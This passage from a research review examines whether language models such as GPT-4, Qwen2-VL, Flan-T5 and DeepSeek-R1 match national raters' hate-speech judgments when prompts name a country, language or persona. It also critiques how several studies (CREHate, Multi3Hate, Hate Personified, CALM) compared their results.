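| United States | 79.27 | 80.26 | 77.34 | 77.09 | 73.32 |
| Australia | 79.62 | 79.59 | 77.95 | 77.40 | 73.48 |
| South Africa | 79.07 | 79.61 | 77.38 | 77.44 | 72.91 |
| Singapore | 79.70 | 79.56 | 78.02 | 77.53 | 73.27 |

Naming the United Kingdom in the prompt did not change GPT-4's agreement with British raters. For the other four countries, naming the country reduced agreement with its raters, by between 0.07 points (Australia) and 1.38 points (Singapore). Whichever country the prompt named, GPT-4 agreed most with American or British labels and least with Singaporean ones. Naming Singapore slightly widened the gap between GPT-4's agreement with American labels and with Singaporean labels, from 5.99 to 6.29 points.

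The 6.5% to 8% of verdicts that changed amount to about 103 to 126 posts. GPT-4 matched Singapore's labels on about 22 fewer posts, so roughly 40 to 52 of the changed verdicts moved towards the Singaporean majority and 62 to 74 moved away from it. If all of them had moved towards it, GPT-4 would have matched 81% to 83% of Singapore's labels, enough to close the gap. The actual split is roughly what would happen if the extra words simply flipped the verdicts on some borderline posts, in either direction.

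In the table, GPT-4 matched Singapore's labels 73.27% of the time when the prompt named Singapore and 73.31% of the time, on average, when it named one of the other four countries. Across all five countries, agreement was about 0.2 percentage points, or three posts, higher when the prompt named the right country than when it named a wrong one. Most of the effect on agreement came from naming any country, right or wrong.

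The prompt's wording may partly explain this. "Hate or not in Australia" could refer to Australian law, a post published in Australia or what Australians think. Lee and colleagues caution that a different prompt, or one with background information about the country, might work better.

Singaporean views may also be difficult to match by prompting, because the raters may hardly share a national view. *Seeing Hate Differently* compared individual answers in CREHate and found that Singaporean raters agreed with each other less often than they agreed with American raters.

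### Languages and country names on memes

Bui and colleagues tried both changes on their memes, using the 2024 models GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL. They first translated the question into each country's main language, so that, for example, the question, the meme and the typed caption were all in German. GPT-4o's agreement rose by 0.3 points (one point is three memes) with German raters and by 0.7 with Chinese raters, and fell by 0.2 with Mexican raters. They report that prompting in a country's own language did not significantly increase agreement with that country's raters in any case, and American labels still had the highest agreement rate in every language.

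The largest change came from asking Qwen2-VL in Hindi. Its agreement rose by 5.1 points with Indian raters, 6.1 with German raters, 5.3 with Mexican raters and 6.5 with Chinese raters. These increases don't require an Indian view of hate speech, since the model may have interpreted the Hindi memes more accurately or used the hate label more often. Using the label more often would raise agreement with all four groups, because each called more than half of the memes hateful.

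In the second test, Bui and colleagues kept the question in English but named the country. The table shows the percentage-point change in agreement with each country's raters on the memes in that country's language.

| Country | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Germany | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| Mexico | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| India | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| China | −1.4 | −2.7 |

Agreement fell in nine of the ten cases and rose in none. This is weak evidence that naming a country lowers agreement, because no single fall in the table was significant and all ten cases use the same 300 memes, but it is better evidence that naming a country doesn't raise agreement much.

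When the country was named, GPT-4o's agreement on the Mandarin memes fell by 1.4 points with Chinese raters and by 3.0 points with American raters, so the American lead shrank from 3.4 points to 1.8. A paper that reported only the gap could present this as progress, even though the model agreed less with Chinese raters.

### A study in which a country cue seemed to help

Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Hate Personified* that geographical cues bring models closer to human raters, and advise platforms to add a post's country or language to the prompt. They also used the CREHate posts, but with two older models, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5. Their prompt read "The following statement was made in", followed by the country and the post. They calculated Cohen's kappa between the model's labels and those of raters from the country in the prompt.

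Adding a country cue significantly raised Flan-T5's kappa for all five countries. The effect sizes, which measure the rise relative to its variability, ranged from 0.71 for the United Kingdom to 1.50 for South Africa. The effect was larger for the United States (1.17) than for Singapore (0.83), so the cue didn't clearly favour the countries outside the core Anglosphere. For GPT-3.5, Masud and colleagues describe closer agreement with the three core Anglosphere countries than with Singapore and South Africa. They tested the cue's effect for significance only on Flan-T5.

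This conflicts less with the GPT-4 results than it seems to, because the prompt named the country where the statement was made, not the country of the person judging it, and that location was usually false. For instance, Lee and colleagues collected only 150 of the 1,580 posts for Singapore, but the Singapore prompt described every post as made there. A platform that knows where a post came from would give the model the true location.

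Masud and colleagues compared the labels produced with each country cue only with those of raters from that country. If naming any country at all makes Flan-T5 label posts more accurately, kappa will rise for all five countries, and it will look as if the model adapted to each one separately. Lee and colleagues could check for this because they scored every prompt against every country's raters.

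Another of Masud and colleagues' experiments suggests that a general improvement is plausible. They told Flan-T5 that a person of a certain gender, ethnicity, religion, education or political outlook had called each post hateful, then scored the model's answers against a single majority label per post. The hint raised kappa from 0.30 to between 0.39 and 0.46, almost regardless of who the person was. Because the hint called every post hateful, it gave no information about which posts were hateful, but it can make the model use the label more readily. The opposite hint, that the person had called the post non-hateful, lowered kappa almost to 0 because the model then labelled at most 3% of posts hateful.

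GPT-3.5's verdicts also changed with the persona it was asked to adopt. It called 56% of posts hateful as a White person and 64% as a Black person, and 47% as a conservative and 53% as a liberal. These results don't show whose views the verdicts moved towards, because Masud and colleagues again compared them with the overall majority label, not with the answers of White, Black, conservative or liberal raters. They warn against using a model as a substitute for raters from a particular group.

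They also tested language cues with GPT-3.5, on 500 posts in each of four languages from existing datasets.

| Kappa by type of prompt | Hindi posts | German posts | French posts | Arabic posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| English prompt naming the language | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Prompt in the posts' language | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Prompt in the posts' language, naming it | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

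Naming the language raised kappa in all eight comparisons, but translating the whole prompt lowered it in every language. Part of the drop comes from invalid answers, which Masud and colleagues count against the model. With the plain Arabic prompt, 222 of the 500 answers were invalid. Without that penalty, kappa would have been about 0.25, still far below the 0.58 from the English prompt. Each post had only one set of human labels, so these figures show how well GPT-3.5 matched those labels but can't show whether it moved from one country's view to another's.

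### Training on raters' answers

Researchers have also tried to build cultural differences into a model through training. In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) added components for cultural features to Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, and trained the system on several tasks, including CREHate. It matched 85.3% of American labels and 81.4% of Singaporean ones. Its agreement was higher than GPT-4's default results for every country, and its gap between the United States and Singapore was 3.9 points, compared with 6.0 for GPT-4.

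The apparently closer match and narrower gap come from an unequal comparison. Shen and colleagues trained their model on labels, but took the GPT-4 figures from Lee and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 no training examples. A fair baseline would be Qwen3-32B trained on the same labels without the cultural components. Shen and colleagues did remove components one at a time, but they tested the results on knowledge about different cultures, not on hate speech.

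The scores also don't require different verdicts for different countries. A system that gave every post a single verdict, the one most countries chose, would match all five countries on the 56.2% of posts where they agree, four on 25.5% and three on 18.3%, which gives an average agreement rate of

$$0.562 + 0.8 \times 0.255 + 0.6 \times 0.183 = 0.876$$

CALM averaged 83.7%, so it could have reached that score by learning the view that most of the countries share. The countries also ranked in the same order as for GPT-4, with the United States first and Singapore last.

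*Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) sets a harder task, predicting how each rater in CREHate will label a post. Its method, which learns from combinations of a rater's traits such as "male, American and Christian", was 77.4% accurate. The best comparison model, a version of BERT given the same background information, reached 76.4%. Removing the new method's representation of the rater lowered its accuracy to 76.2%, so that representation added only about one percentage point.

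That point may not reflect culture. The researchers split the posts between training and testing but used the same raters in both, so the method could learn how strict particular people were. They also tested it on two versions of a phrase, one insulting women and the other insulting men. The method predicted that women would be more likely than men to find either version hateful, whereas the predictions of a model that captured raters' perspectives might have depended on which group was insulted. Women may just be stricter raters, and the researchers say they are unsure whether the method captures culture.

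### Reasoning models

The evidence so far doesn't show that reasoning models match a country's raters better because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, though doing so might help them take another person's point of view. In the same 2025 study, OpenAI's GPT-5 received a profile of each CREHate rater and correctly predicted 71.1% of the individual answers, which is close to how often two raters from the same country agree. The study didn't test GPT-5 without the profiles, so it can't show whether they helped. It did test Llama 2, a model from 2023, both ways, and Llama 2 was 57.2% accurate without the profiles and 56.8% accurate with them. Giving it five examples of the rater's earlier answers raised its accuracy to 61.5%.

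Pihulski and Kocoń (2025), in *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, tested nationality more directly. They asked two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, to judge 297 tweets about the 2020 American election as a described person would. Each description combined a political position (far-right, moderately conservative, centrist or progressive) with a nationality (American, Polish or Russian). The tweets were in English for American personas and translated for Polish and Russian ones, so the study can't separate the effects of nationality and language.

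Even when both the nationality and the language changed, DeepSeek-R1's verdicts differed between the three nationalities on only about 8% to 9% of tweets, and o4-mini's results were similar. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Pihulski and Kocoń asked each question five times and dropped cases where the answers split three to two. Politics had a much larger effect. Correlations between far-right and progressive verdicts ranged from −0.37 to 0.01, while far-right verdicts in different languages correlated at 0.79 to 0.93.

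The profiles probably explain much of this contrast. The moderate conservative's profile included a dislike of extreme rhetoric from both sides and the kinds of tweet she might find offensive, while nationality was given in a single word. The models could therefore follow a description of someone's political taste without having learned how Polish or Russian readers differ from American ones. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote its reasoning in English for 86% of the prompts and never in Polish, so translating a prompt doesn't necessarily change the language the model reasons in.

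Pihulski and Kocoń treat consistency across languages as a strength, but it could equally be a failure in a model that should represent national differences. They used no human ratings, so their results show how many verdicts changed but not whether the changes were right. In 2026, Saakyan and colleagues compared recent models with human raters and found that neither tuned nor reasoning models reliably emulated raters from diverse cultures.

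Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the CREHate or Multi3Hate country prompts with a reasoning model. Researchers could adapt the design of *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), which asks a model what share of a broad pool of people would find a post offensive and whether one particular rater would, with and without an instruction to reason about that rater's background. To study countries, they would collect the model's default verdict and a verdict for each country on the same posts, then score all of them against every country's raters. Counting the hate labels under each prompt would also show whether the model had only become stricter or more lenient.
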